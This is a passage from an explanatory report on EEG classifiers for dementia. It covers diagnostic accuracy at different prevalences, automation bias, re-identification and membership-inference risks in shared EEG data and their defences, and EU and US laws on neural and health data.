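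It is still disputed whether medical devices will stay under both sets of rules. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, which would have given companies a single procedure, but that the Council wanted parallel rules and prevailed. Health Action International had campaigned against Parliament's plan in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that medical AI would still be called "high-risk" but lose the duties that go with the label.

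The same question arises again in the revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. Parliament's public health committee approved its position in early December 2026 and kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning may still be right. In an earlier progress report (2026), the Council of the European Union expected Parliament to vote in early 2027, so the law has not changed yet.

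Merging the procedures would spare companies from proving the same thing twice. But the merged procedure should still require companies to use data that suit the place where an EEG classifier will be used, because the classifier tested in five countries failed in different ways at different clinics.

### The same test in two clinics

Stand-alone use is risky even if a classifier is as accurate as claimed. Suppose a test with 82% sensitivity and 82% specificity, close to the average accuracy of the strictest AHEPA studies, is used on 1,000 people in each of two settings. In the first, perhaps a general screening programme, 5% of people have the disease, and in the second, perhaps a memory clinic, 30% do.

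| Per 1,000 people tested | 5% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 41 | 246 |
| Missed | 9 | 54 |
| Wrongly flagged | 171 | 126 |
| All positive results | 212 | 372 |
| Positive results that are right | 19% | 66% |
| Negative results that are right | 98.9% | 91.4% |

In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

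At 5% prevalence, about four of every five people with a positive result do not have the disease. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the memory clinic, but there are 19 people without the disease for every one who has it, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false positives. For 90% of positive results to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.5%.

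The negative results look better than they are, because at 5% prevalence a doctor who told everyone they were well without testing them would be right 95% of the time. A negative EEG result is right 98.9% of the time, but nine people with the disease are falsely reassured.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the AHEPA patients and controls were unusually easy to tell apart. They also rely on sensitivity and specificity being the same in both settings, but these differed in the five-country study.

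### Errors that stay with one person

A longer recording or a second test would correct most of a classifier's mistakes only if the errors were largely independent of each other. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 17% of segments, and each error is independent of the others. A majority vote over 50 segments would then be wrong for fewer than one patient in a million. If the errors are instead concentrated in certain people, so that the classifier mislabels nearly all of their segments and very few of anyone else's, voting would correct few of them.

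A preprint from September 2025, *Evaluating the Generalizability of EEG-Based AI Models in Alzheimer's and Dementia Diagnosis*, suggests that real errors are often persistent in this way. The researchers trained a neural network on the AHEPA recordings, holding out one person at a time and tracking the predictions for that person during training. Average accuracy was as high as 83%. But the network scored below chance on some people throughout training, while it classified others perfectly after a single pass through the data.

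The researchers see the instant successes as a sign of spurious memorisation. This explanation is puzzling because the network had not trained on the person being tested. A network that has barely started to learn may give almost everyone the same answer, which will be completely right for people who have that diagnosis. The persistent errors matter more for patients, because a person whose healthy brain rhythms resemble those of Alzheimer's patients may get the wrong answer every time.

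This affects how useful a second EEG is. In the screening example, suppose the clinic repeats the EEG for all 212 people with a positive result. If errors were independent, about 34 people with the disease and 31 without it would test positive again, and 52% of the repeated positives would be right. If each person got the same result as before, all 212 would test positive again and only 19% of the positives would be right, but the doctor would be more confident in them. The preprint tracked people across training, not across recordings on different days, so it does not show how often a new EEG would repeat the error. Until someone has measured this, a clinic should confirm a positive EEG with a different kind of test.

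### What diagnostic criteria ask of EEG

Current guidelines do not base a diagnosis on EEG alone. The 2024 American criteria for Alzheimer's disease omit it, and European experts give it only a narrow role. The Movement Disorder Society's 2015 criteria for Parkinson's disease start from slowness of movement together with tremor at rest or stiffness, and do not use EEG.

EEG has a clearer role in dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease related to Parkinson's that often causes visual hallucinations and large changes in alertness. The 2017 consensus criteria of the Dementia with Lewy Bodies Consortium list slow activity at the back of the head that fluctuates in the theta range or just below alpha as a supportive biomarker. A supportive biomarker can help a doctor evaluate the patient but does not count towards the formal diagnosis.

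If a patient with dementia has fluctuating alertness but no other core symptom of dementia with Lewy bodies, the diagnosis is "possible" dementia with Lewy bodies, and a resting EEG cannot raise it to "probable", however typical of the disease the EEG is. The diagnosis becomes "probable" if a scan shows that dopamine-producing cells take up less of a tracer than normal, or if an overnight sleep study shows that the muscles do not relax during dreaming sleep. The sleep study uses EEG electrodes to identify the stage of sleep, but the abnormality is in the muscles.

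Alzheimer's blood tests are a useful comparison because they measure proteins linked to the disease, and their published results are much better than those of EEG. The FDA cleared two more in August 2026, bringing the total to four (O'Sullivan, 2026, *FDA clears 2 new Alzheimer's blood tests*). Roche's new test is cleared from age 55 and C2N Diagnostics' PrecivityAD2 from age 40, both only for people with signs of cognitive decline.

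In C2N's study of its test in 1,142 people with signs of cognitive decline, 97.6% of positive results and 93.1% of negative results matched amyloid scans or spinal-fluid tests. The company also reports that 17.3% of participants fell into a "likely positive" group, and 77.3% of that group had amyloid. The test is not for screening or stand-alone diagnosis, one reason being that a person can have amyloid in the brain and memory problems from another cause. It would be strange to trust an EEG classifier alone when doctors may not rely solely on a test this accurate.

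### What a wrong result does to a patient

The FDA's summary for BrainSee lists the harms of a falsely high score: distress, unnecessary procedures, side effects from unnecessary treatment, and delay in finding the real cause of the symptoms. The delay may well be the worst of these, because doctors may be able to treat or remove the real cause, such as a vitamin deficiency, depression or a medicine. A patient wrongly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease may never have the blood test or medication review that would have helped.

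An EEG result alone should not lead to lecanemab or donanemab, because doctors have to confirm amyloid before prescribing them. But they can prescribe older drugs such as donepezil on a clinical diagnosis, and these can slow the heart and cause fainting. If a classifier mislabels dementia with Lewy bodies as Alzheimer's disease, a doctor who trusts the label could also prescribe an antipsychotic without knowing that the patient may react severely to it.

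A false negative delays examination, treatment and planning. A person in the early stages can still decide who should manage their money or what care they want, but may be unable to by the time symptoms are obvious. False reassurance can also stop the family from seeking help again.

People tend to follow a computer's suggestions, so clinicians may miss many of these errors, even though they would catch them by weighing the score with other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

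Explaining a model's predictions may not stop clinicians from being misled by them. Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding images that showed what the model had relied on did not help significantly. This is a reason to doubt that the SHAP graphs in the Örebro work would protect patients from a wrong score.

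Neither experiment used EEG, but over-reliance could easily be worse with EEG software. A radiologist can look at the mammogram and disagree with the computer, while most family doctors cannot read an EEG and have only the score. The FDA lists over-reliance among BrainSee's risks, and doctors in the company's own usability test made mistakes that could lead to it. The 15 participants, specialists and other physicians trained to care for people with cognitive impairment, had the instructions available but made three errors in which they misunderstood the software's output or purpose.

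NEBA's design offers some protection because the clinician has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the result. A label instruction to consider other evidence offers much less, because clinicians can read the score first and then look for evidence that agrees with it.

### Where there are few specialists

The best argument for using EEG more widely is that many patients will never see a specialist. Neuroelectrics' *The Alzheimer's Diagnosis Gap* (2026) estimates that 75% of Alzheimer's cases worldwide go undiagnosed. The company sells EEG equipment and so has a commercial interest in the figure, but the shortage of specialists is real. If a patient also cannot get a scan or a spinal-fluid test, the alternative to an imperfect EEG may be no assessment at all.

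This argument is stronger than the low predictive values suggest. Suppose 1,000 people have memory complaints, 300 of them have dementia, and the region's only specialist can see 372. The specialist would see about 112 people with dementia if the 372 were chosen at random, but 246 if they were the 372 with a positive EEG.

But the EEG is used here for triage. It decides who is examined first, and the specialist still makes the diagnosis. Accuracy that is good enough for triage can be far too low for diagnosis. The 126 people who were wrongly flagged lose some time and have a worrying wait, but if the EEG were the diagnosis, they would be told that they had dementia.

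A clinic using the EEG for triage also needs a different cut-off, probably one that accepts more false alarms to reduce the 54 missed cases. It should invite the people it clears to return if their symptoms get worse. It should also compare the EEG with a short cognitive test or an interview with a relative, since these cost almost nothing and would make the EEG an unnecessary expense if they chose patients just as well.

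The plan fails where there is no specialist, because a positive triage result then becomes the diagnosis by default. NEBA's safeguard would not help, since it starts with a qualified clinician's examination. A health programme in such a place should arrange specialist assessments before it buys headsets, even if the specialist sees patients by video or visits once a month. In the meantime, a local nurse or doctor can check the patient's thyroid, vitamin B12, mood and medicines, whatever the EEG shows.

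## Identifying people from shared EEG recordings

Sharing EEG recordings for research puts patients at some risk even if no clinic uses the resulting classifier. A hospital removes the names first, but EEG signals differ from person to person, so someone who has another recording of a patient with the name attached may be able to match it to the shared one. Researchers call this re-identification.

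### A signature in the background of the spectrum

Demuru and Fraschini (2020), in *EEG fingerprinting*, found a personal signature in a part of the EEG that many analyses discard as background. A plot of EEG power against frequency has peaks, such as the alpha rhythm, on top of a smooth fall from low frequencies to high ones. This fall is the aperiodic component, which belongs to no particular rhythm. Two numbers describe it at each electrode:

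log₁₀ power = offset − slope × log₁₀ frequency

The offset sets the overall height of the curve, and the slope sets how steeply it falls. Power at 20 Hz is half the power at 10 Hz with a slope of 1, and a quarter with a slope of 2.

The recordings came from a public dataset of 109 people, who wore 64 electrodes and rested for one minute with their eyes open and one minute with them closed. After excluding people whose recordings had too many artefacts, Demuru and Fraschini kept 95 people's eyes-open recordings and 100 people's eyes-closed recordings. They cut each minute into five 12-second segments and represented each segment by its 64 offsets or its 64 slopes. Two segments counted as a match if the distance between their lists of numbers was below a cut-off.

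A matcher like this can accept two different people as the same person, or reject two segments that come from one person. A looser cut-off causes more of the first error and fewer of the second. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where both are equally common, and it is 50% for guessing.

| Feature | Equal error rate, eyes open | Equal error rate, eyes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 7.9% | 5.7% |
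| Slope | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Offset and slope | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Relative theta power | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Relative alpha power | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| Relative beta power | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Relative gamma power | 11.2% | 19.7% |

The 17.1% is probably a misprint. For the same combination, the paper gives an area of 0.019 under the curve that plots one kind of error against the other. If both error rates are 17.1% at some point on that curve, the area must be at least 0.171 × 0.171, or 0.029.

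All five segments came from the same minute, so the electrodes had not moved and their contact with the skin had hardly changed. Either could have made the segments look alike. Demuru and Fraschini list the single session as a limitation. They also tested eyes-open and eyes-closed recordings separately, so their results do not show that one can be matched to the other. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) overstate the finding in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* when they cite it as evidence that the signature is stable across sessions.

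### Matches on other days and other headsets

Better evidence comes from research on logging in to devices with brain waves, where the second recording is always made later. In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) used 6,007 sessions from 345 people, recorded with three medical-grade headsets during word-memory tasks. They trained a neural network on 230 people and tested it on 100 others, comparing one-second segments of EEG from a person's first session with segments from later sessions. The overall equal error rate was 10.3%.

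| Second recording | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| One day later | 6.7% |
| In the second month | 7.2% |
| One year later | 14.3% |
| On another headset from the same manufacturer | 12.5–12.6% |
| On a headset from a different manufacturer | 39–44% |

The result in the last row may be due more to the training data than to EEG itself. Only nine of the training cases involved a switch between those two makes, compared with 122 people who had used both headsets from the same manufacturer.

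In *NeuroShield*, the same researchers (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2026) built a matcher that accepts any arrangement of electrodes. They trained it on 15,762 people, 14,987 of them from a single public collection of hospital recordings. With one second of EEG from the word-memory data, its error was 16.8% when they applied it unchanged and 7.7% after further training on other people from that dataset. With four seconds, the error fell to 5.5%. On a consumer headset with 14 electrodes, the error was 14.8% for one second and 9.6% for four, but this dataset had only 30 people and their sessions were at most a few days apart.

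In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested a situation closer to data sharing, in which someone tries to link two separately released sessions. The best method matched 90.8% of single trials from the second session to the right person among 54 people who had imagined hand movements, compared with 1.9% expected from guessing.

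Less capable methods do much worse across sessions. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), one simple matcher's error rose from 7.6% within a session to 35.4% between sessions. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that identifying people reliably over long periods remains a significant challenge.

These results may not apply to people with dementia. The participants in the word-memory study were 27 years old on average, and *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly used healthy people. The EEG slows as dementia progresses, so a patient's EEG signature could change faster than a healthy person's. It could also be more distinctive. Only a test on patients recorded more than once would show whether either is true.

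### What someone would need to name a patient

A match shows that two recordings probably come from the same person, but it does not supply a name. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates the risk of singling out, which means telling one person's data apart from everyone else's, separately from the risk of re-identification, which means attaching an identity to it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expert panel gave raw EEG a 3 for singling out and a 2 for re-identification. The re-identification score is low mainly because hardly any public collections of named brain recordings exist to search.

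The ratings deserve some scepticism. Only four people took part in the discussion group that covered EEG, and the panel consisted of brain-imaging researchers, who benefit from shared data. The panel also gave the power spectrum a 4 for singling out, higher than the raw signal, but anyone with the raw signal can calculate the spectrum, so raw EEG should score at least as high. However, the argument about missing databases is strong and does not depend on the ratings.

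Even with a named database, a search would produce many false matches. If someone compared an anonymous patient's recording with those of a headset company's 100,000 named users, using a matcher with a 7.7% error rate, about 7,700 strangers would match. If 1% of the users shared the patient's sex and year of birth, filtering by those details would still leave about 77 strangers. Pernet and colleagues cite the same effect for MRI scans with the face removed, where correct identification fell from 9.6% with 157 candidates to 0.03% with 865,000. The patient may also not be in the database. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (2025), a study of heart recordings from 109 people, describes a method that identified people with 85% accuracy but wrongly matched 15.6% of those who were not in the dataset.

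A person is easier to identify from a whole recording than from one second of it. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan pooled 50 trials per decision, one method's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.7% among the 54 people, and from 88.3% to 100% in a second dataset of nine. But some sessions would fail to match however long they lasted, because in the word-memory data a session's samples tended to be either mostly close to the person's first session or mostly far from it.

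For most patients the risk today is therefore low. The organisations best placed to make a match already have named recordings, and a hospital that has recorded the patient before can look up the diagnosis. This will change if people start to use EEG headsets at home. A company that stores months of EEG under a customer's account would have the named recording that is missing for most patients today, and logging in by brain wave would require one for every user. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) warns that such long records could support inferences about neurological decline as well as identification. A hospital cannot recall a recording once others have downloaded it, so a patient who agrees to release one today could also be identified with the matching methods and databases available in ten years.

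### Age, sex and disease

Someone who knows whose recording it is can also use it to learn things the person never disclosed. The age-estimating network described earlier was off by 6.6 years on average for normal recordings. Pernet and colleagues list sex among the traits researchers can infer from EEG. In brain MRI, *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 0.68 and 0.95 for sex, using features from models not trained to recognise it. A headset that keeps the raw signal and releases only a short summary can still reveal such traits. *NeuroPriv* (2026) counts any successful prediction of sex, age group or identity from such a summary as a leak.

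Disease is the most sensitive thing to infer from an EEG recording, and every classifier in the earlier sections can be used to infer it. If an insurer or employer ran such a classifier on headset users, with the roughly 82% accuracy of the strictest AHEPA studies, most of the people it flagged would be healthy, and they could be refused insurance as a result.

### Whether a person's data trained a model

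Even if a hospital keeps its recordings private and releases only a trained model, an attacker can try membership inference, described earlier. The attacker usually checks whether the model responds to a person's recording as it does to data it was trained on, for instance with unusual confidence. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021), most successful attacks need some of the training data or similar data. Some also use the model's parameters, while others need only unlimited access to its outputs.

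Patients are easiest to identify from a model that has memorised them. The network that Brookshire and colleagues trained was almost always right about unseen segments from people in its training data, but little better than guessing on segments from new people. A gap that large could reveal whose recordings were used in training. However, all the segments came from the original recordings, so the experiment does not show whether a recording from another day would also reveal that someone had taken part.

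Wang and Rahmani (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, warn that knowing someone took part in a study can reveal private information about them. In the AHEPA dataset, 59 of the 88 people had dementia, so someone who learned only that a neighbour was included could infer a 67% chance that the neighbour had dementia. If a dataset contains only patients, membership reveals the diagnosis with certainty.

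### What the AHEPA dataset reveals without the EEG

The AHEPA dataset lists each person's age, sex, diagnosis and MMSE score alongside the EEG signals. These details may be a greater risk than the signals, because using them to identify someone requires no second recording and no technical skill.

About half of the 36 Alzheimer's patients are probably the only one in the group of their age and sex. With the MMSE score included, about 96% are unique. These estimates assume equal numbers of men and women and ages that follow a bell curve. The standard deviation *s* is 7.9 years, so the chance that two patients have the same age in whole years is about 1 ÷ (2*s*√π), or 3.6%. A patient therefore shares both age and sex with an average of 0.6 of the other 35.

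If only one row lists a 71-year-old man, a neighbour who knows that he took part could find his diagnosis and test score, even though the row does not name him. Pernet and colleagues call this a background attack, and they cite an analysis that found a higher risk of identification from demographic details than from clinical scores. Giving ages in five-year bands would reduce the risk, because each Alzheimer's patient would then share a band and sex with about three others. But researchers use exact ages to check whether a classifier has merely learned to recognise older people, and bands would make this check less precise.

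OpenNeuro releases data under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone copy and use them for any purpose. Users do not have to apply for access or promise not to identify people, so the licence adds no protection.

### Consent when memory is failing

Open release of EEG data is harder for a patient to understand than the recording itself. The patient has to imagine strangers using the data for purposes nobody has thought of yet, with methods that do not yet exist. Even an MMSE score as low as the average among AHEPA's Alzheimer's patients does not settle whether a person can consent, because that ability depends on the decision. Someone may understand what it means to wear a cap for a quarter of an hour but be unable to weigh up permanent publication. Researchers should therefore ask about the recording and the release separately, and check that patients understand the release by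 having them explain it in their own words.

When a patient cannot consent, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, requires consent from a legally authorised representative. Researchers must also seek the patient's own agreement if the patient can give it. A daughter can judge fairly well whether an EEG would distress her father, but she may have no idea whether he would have wanted his data shared openly. It is better to ask people early in the disease, while they can still decide for themselves, and to note their wishes about later recordings too.

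Patients can leave a study at any time, but even those who understood everything they agreed to cannot fully withdraw their data, because nobody can delete every copy of a dataset as widely used as AHEPA. Identifying a patient could also affect relatives who never consented, since some frontotemporal dementia is inherited.

### What it costs to hide identity

Researchers have tried to remove the signature while keeping the useful part of the signal. Muhaimin and Nagarajan worked with covariance, which measures how the signals at each pair of electrodes vary together. Their method moves each person's average covariance most of the way to the group average and makes the spread around that average more similar from person to person. They tested it on two datasets of imagined movements.

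| | 9 people, before → after | 54 people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, best of five covariance methods | 90.8% → 15.6% | 90.8% → 9.9% |
| Identification from power at each electrode | 84.3% → 72.7% | 69.0% → 33.6% |
| Identification by a neural network using the signal | 94.4% → 83.3% | 79.1% → 38.1% |
| Identification by chance | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy in recognising the imagined movement | 71.9% → 64.9% | 65.1% → 63.0% |

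The method works well against attacks that use covariance and poorly against others. An earlier defence, reproduced in the same study, had the opposite weakness. On the smaller dataset, it cut identification by the neural network from 68.7% to 8.5% but left the best covariance method at 90.8%. Adding enough noise for differential privacy reduced covariance-based identification on that dataset to between 21.7% and 34.2%, but also reduced accuracy on the movement task to 29–36%, where guessing gives 25%.

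The modest losses in performance shown in the table cannot be extrapolated to dementia. Each participant imagined several movements, so the differences between movements remain after all participants are given the same average. A dementia patient, however, has the same diagnosis in every segment. Suppose two patients have average theta shares of 0.28 and 0.32, and two healthy people have 0.18 and 0.22. Shifting all four averages to 0.25 removes the differences that help identify each person, but it also removes the difference between the patients and the healthy people.

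Shifting the patients to 0.30 and the healthy people to 0.20 would write the diagnosis into the data, so any classifier tested on that data would look perfect. A clinic also could not process a new patient this way, because it would need to know the diagnosis first.

Lin and colleagues found the same conflict in three large pretrained EEG models. They removed every direction in which people's average features differed. This improved recognition of a person's state by 6 to 12 percentage points in their main tests when each person had been recorded in two states, such as rest and mental arithmetic. They could not meaningfully measure the loss in diagnostic performance on the AHEPA data, because the method necessarily also removes the difference between patients and controls. A more flexible model could still recover some information about identity afterwards.

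A more selective defence might remove only the aperiodic component, the non-rhythmic background of the EEG. Lin and colleagues cite a study that found Alzheimer's changes in the rhythms but not in this background, although other researchers dispute this. If the study is right, removing the background should reduce diagnostic accuracy only slightly. But it would not protect patients much. Removing it lowered the accuracy of identifying people by 9 to 19 points in two of the three models and made no measurable difference in the third.

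Sharing synthetic recordings, generated by a model trained on real ones, avoids publishing any patient's actual EEG. But the model can memorise its training data and reproduce something very close to a real person's recording. Pernet and colleagues raise this problem for brain scans and recommend testing for it. Their evidence does not show how much accuracy a dementia classifier would lose by training on synthetic EEG, and the classifier would still need testing on real patients.

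### Open or controlled access

Controlled access leaves the signal unchanged, so it does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. Researchers apply for the data, explain how they plan to use it and agree not to identify anyone. Such terms influence people who intend to follow them. The NeuroShield paper left REVE, a leading EEG model, out of its comparison because REVE's terms do not permit biometric identification. A dishonest user would ignore the terms, but the institution would at least know who had received the data.

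Restricting access to EEG recordings to protect privacy makes research harder. Miltiadous and colleagues say that privacy rules, ethics approvals and the practical difficulties of sharing have split the field into small datasets whose results nobody can compare. Their own review was possible because many researchers had used the same open data. Requiring applications for access would have kept some of them away, and probably some of the people who could check their work. Sharing also saves money. Pernet and colleagues cite an estimate that collecting the data again for 913 publications from one brain-imaging initiative would have cost $0.89–1.71 billion. Federated learning can reduce the need to move recordings, but outsiders then cannot inspect the data for errors.

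Restricting the AHEPA dataset now would achieve little, because so many people already have it. For new datasets, hospitals could openly release single recordings, with ages in bands, from patients who understood and accepted this, and require an application for exact ages and test scores. Repeated recordings of the same patient need the most protection. Researchers need them to study how dementia progresses, but they are also good for training identity matchers. In the NeuroShield experiments, data from people with several sessions generally improved the matcher more than data from people with only one.

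## Laws on neural and health data

The legal protection of an EEG recording depends at least as much on who made it as on what it contains. If an American hospital records the EEG of a man with memory complaints, federal health privacy law applies. If he makes the recording at home with a headset he bought, that law usually does not apply, and his protection depends largely on which state he lives in. In the European Union, a hospital must follow rules that still apply after it removes his name from the recording.

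### In an American hospital

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main federal health privacy law in the United States. Its Privacy Rule binds health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital can use a patient's EEG for treatment, billing and its own operations without asking the patient. It normally needs the patient's written authorisation, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board, to give researchers a recording with the patient's name on it.

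It needs neither if it de-identifies the recording first. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, and HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two ways to de-identify data.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most address details, all dates except the year, record numbers and device serial numbers. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Staff have to check the contents of an EEG file as well as its name, because the widely used EDF format has header fields for the patient's identity and the recording date.

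Safe Harbor lets the hospital keep the patient's sex, diagnosis, test scores and exact age up to 89. The AHEPA table would therefore pass if everyone in it was under 90, even though these details single out nearly all of its Alzheimer's patients.

The alternative is Expert Determination. Someone with statistical expertise has to conclude, and document, that the risk of the recipient identifying the patient is very small, even if the recipient combines the recording with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no number for "very small". An expert could reasonably approve sending the man's EEG to a university that has no other recordings of him, but not to a headset company where he has an account.

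Neither the rule nor the guidance settles whether an EEG is itself an identifier. The list of 18 identifiers does not mention brain recordings, but it includes biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and any other unique identifying characteristic. The experiments that matched people's recordings across days support counting EEG as an identifier. The argument against is that there are no named EEG collections to search, as there are for fingerprints. Researchers generally treat an EEG as de-identified once the names and dates are removed.

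A hospital that knows about the matching experiments can still use Safe Harbor, because HHS says that knowing of re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge that someone could identify the patients in a particular dataset. Safe Harbor is therefore a poor fit for EEG, since removing listed identifiers such as names and dates protects patients less as matching methods improve. Expert Determination at least requires someone to consider the risk of re-identification.

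### When the recording goes to a vendor

When a hospital sends a patient's EEG to a company that runs a dementia classifier, the company becomes a business associate under HIPAA and must sign a contract that limits what it does with the data. But the contract may allow the company to de-identify the recording and keep a copy. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* explains that the Privacy Rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of data de-identified by either of its two methods. The company could then sell the EEG or train its next product on it, and HIPAA would not require a buyer to promise not to identify the patient.

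State privacy laws may not protect patients' EEG data. The *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026), for example, exempts most hospitals, their business associates and patient information de-identified under HIPAA. California goes further than most states by prohibiting people from re-identifying such information, with a few exceptions, and requiring contracts for its sale to include the prohibition.

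The hospital can protect the patient better through its own contract. It could forbid the vendor to keep de-identified copies, or it could send researchers a HIPAA "limited data set", which may include dates but requires the researchers to agree not to identify or contact the patients.

The man can also take the recording outside HIPAA himself. He has a right to a copy, and if he uploads it to an app unconnected to the hospital, the app's developer does not have to follow the Privacy Rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against unfair or deceptive practices. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos writes that the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is likely to cover neural data too, but that the agency has to judge unfair or deceptive practices case by case.

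### On a headset in Colorado or California

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to add neural data to its general privacy law. *House Bill 24-1058* defines neural data as information from measuring the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves outside them) that a device can process or help to process. EEG data clearly meet this definition.

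The bill is less clear about when an EEG counts as sensitive data, which receives the strongest protection. It added "biological data" to the list of sensitive data, defined it as data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes", and stated that it includes neural data. This could mean that all neural data is sensitive, or that neural data is sensitive only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify people. Under the second reading, data that a headset collects only to measure concentration would not be sensitive.

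The legislature's findings favour the wider reading. They describe neural data as extremely sensitive and as always containing information that may link it to a person. The evidence on matching does not support "always", but the legislators evidently wanted to protect neural data in general. A company could reply that the same list covers genetic and biometric data that "may be processed" to identify someone, so the legislators could have used that wording for neural data but chose to refer to its use instead. The dispute matters less for a headset that estimates the risk of dementia, because Colorado already treated data revealing a health condition as sensitive.

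Under the *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021), the company needs the man's consent before processing his EEG if the EEG counts as sensitive data. He must consent through a clear, affirmative act that shows specific and informed agreement. Accepting general terms of use does not count, nor does agreement obtained through a manipulative screen design. But the law applies only to companies that process the data of at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year, or 25,000 if they also earn money from selling personal data. A start-up with 20,000 headset users in the state would therefore not need his consent under this law. The law also exempts patient information held by hospitals and their business associates under HIPAA.

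California's *SB 1223* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025, added neural data directly to the state's list of sensitive personal information, so it avoids Colorado's ambiguity about identification. Its definition of neural data also covers the central and peripheral nervous systems, but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information", such as a mood guessed from typing speed.

The protection is weaker. According to CalMatters' *SB 1223* (2024), California gives the man a right to tell the company to limit its use of the EEG to what is needed for the service he would reasonably expect. The company can start using the EEG without his consent, and he has to find the option to limit that use, which is hard for someone with failing memory. He does not have this right if the company processes the data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about him. The law also exempts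 medical information covered by HIPAA or California's medical privacy law, and most small companies fall below its thresholds.

### Later state laws and the federal bills

Later laws mostly follow Colorado in requiring consent. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to cover neural data. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls this the most extensive state framework at that time, because it often requires separate consent for each purpose and each third party. Connecticut's rules took effect in July 2026. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes Vermont as the fifth state to protect neural data in *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). Delaware followed when its governor signed an amendment on 2 September 2026.

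| State | In force from | What a headset company must do | Smallest company covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Get consent before processing | Data of 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if it sells data |
| California | January 2025 | Let users limit the use | Revenue above about $26.6 million, data of 100,000 residents or households bought, sold or shared, or half its revenue from selling or sharing data |
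| Montana | October 2025 | Get separate consents for different uses and recipients | No minimum |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Get consent before processing | No minimum |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Get consent before processing | Data of 10,000 residents |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Get consent, and process only what the purpose reasonably requires | Sensitive data of 3,000 residents |

Connecticut already covers every business that processes sensitive data, whatever its size. Delaware's privacy law threshold is therefore not the lowest in the nation for a headset company, although the state government calls it the lowest in *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (Delaware News, 2026).

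Vermont's purpose limit would make the most difference to dementia research by companies. Suppose the man consents to a headset that helps him practise concentration. Cooley argues that the company could not license his EEG to pharmaceutical researchers or use it to train other firms' models unless that was reasonably necessary for the original purpose. Training the company's own concentration software might count as necessary, but the act does not settle this. Selling the data also requires consent, but transferring the recordings to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale under the act.

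A company can avoid these limits by de-identifying the data, but Vermont's test requires more than removing names. It requires that nobody could reasonably link the data to a person or infer information about that person. The company must also publicly promise not to re-identify the data and bind anyone who receives it to the same commitment. It is debatable whether a raw EEG can ever pass this test, because some matchers work well across sessions.

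Another weakness is that only Vermont's attorney general can enforce the act, and until mid-2029 companies get 60 days to fix correctable violations. A separate Vermont bill, H.814, was one of several 2026 proposals that would have let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). Legislators removed its binding provisions before passing it, leaving a statement of rights and a study due in January 2027.

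The U.S. Congress has not passed a law on neural data. Three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act) on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill appears not to have advanced since, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would mainly direct the FTC to study how to protect neural data, so even if it passed, an EEG headset company would have few new duties at first.

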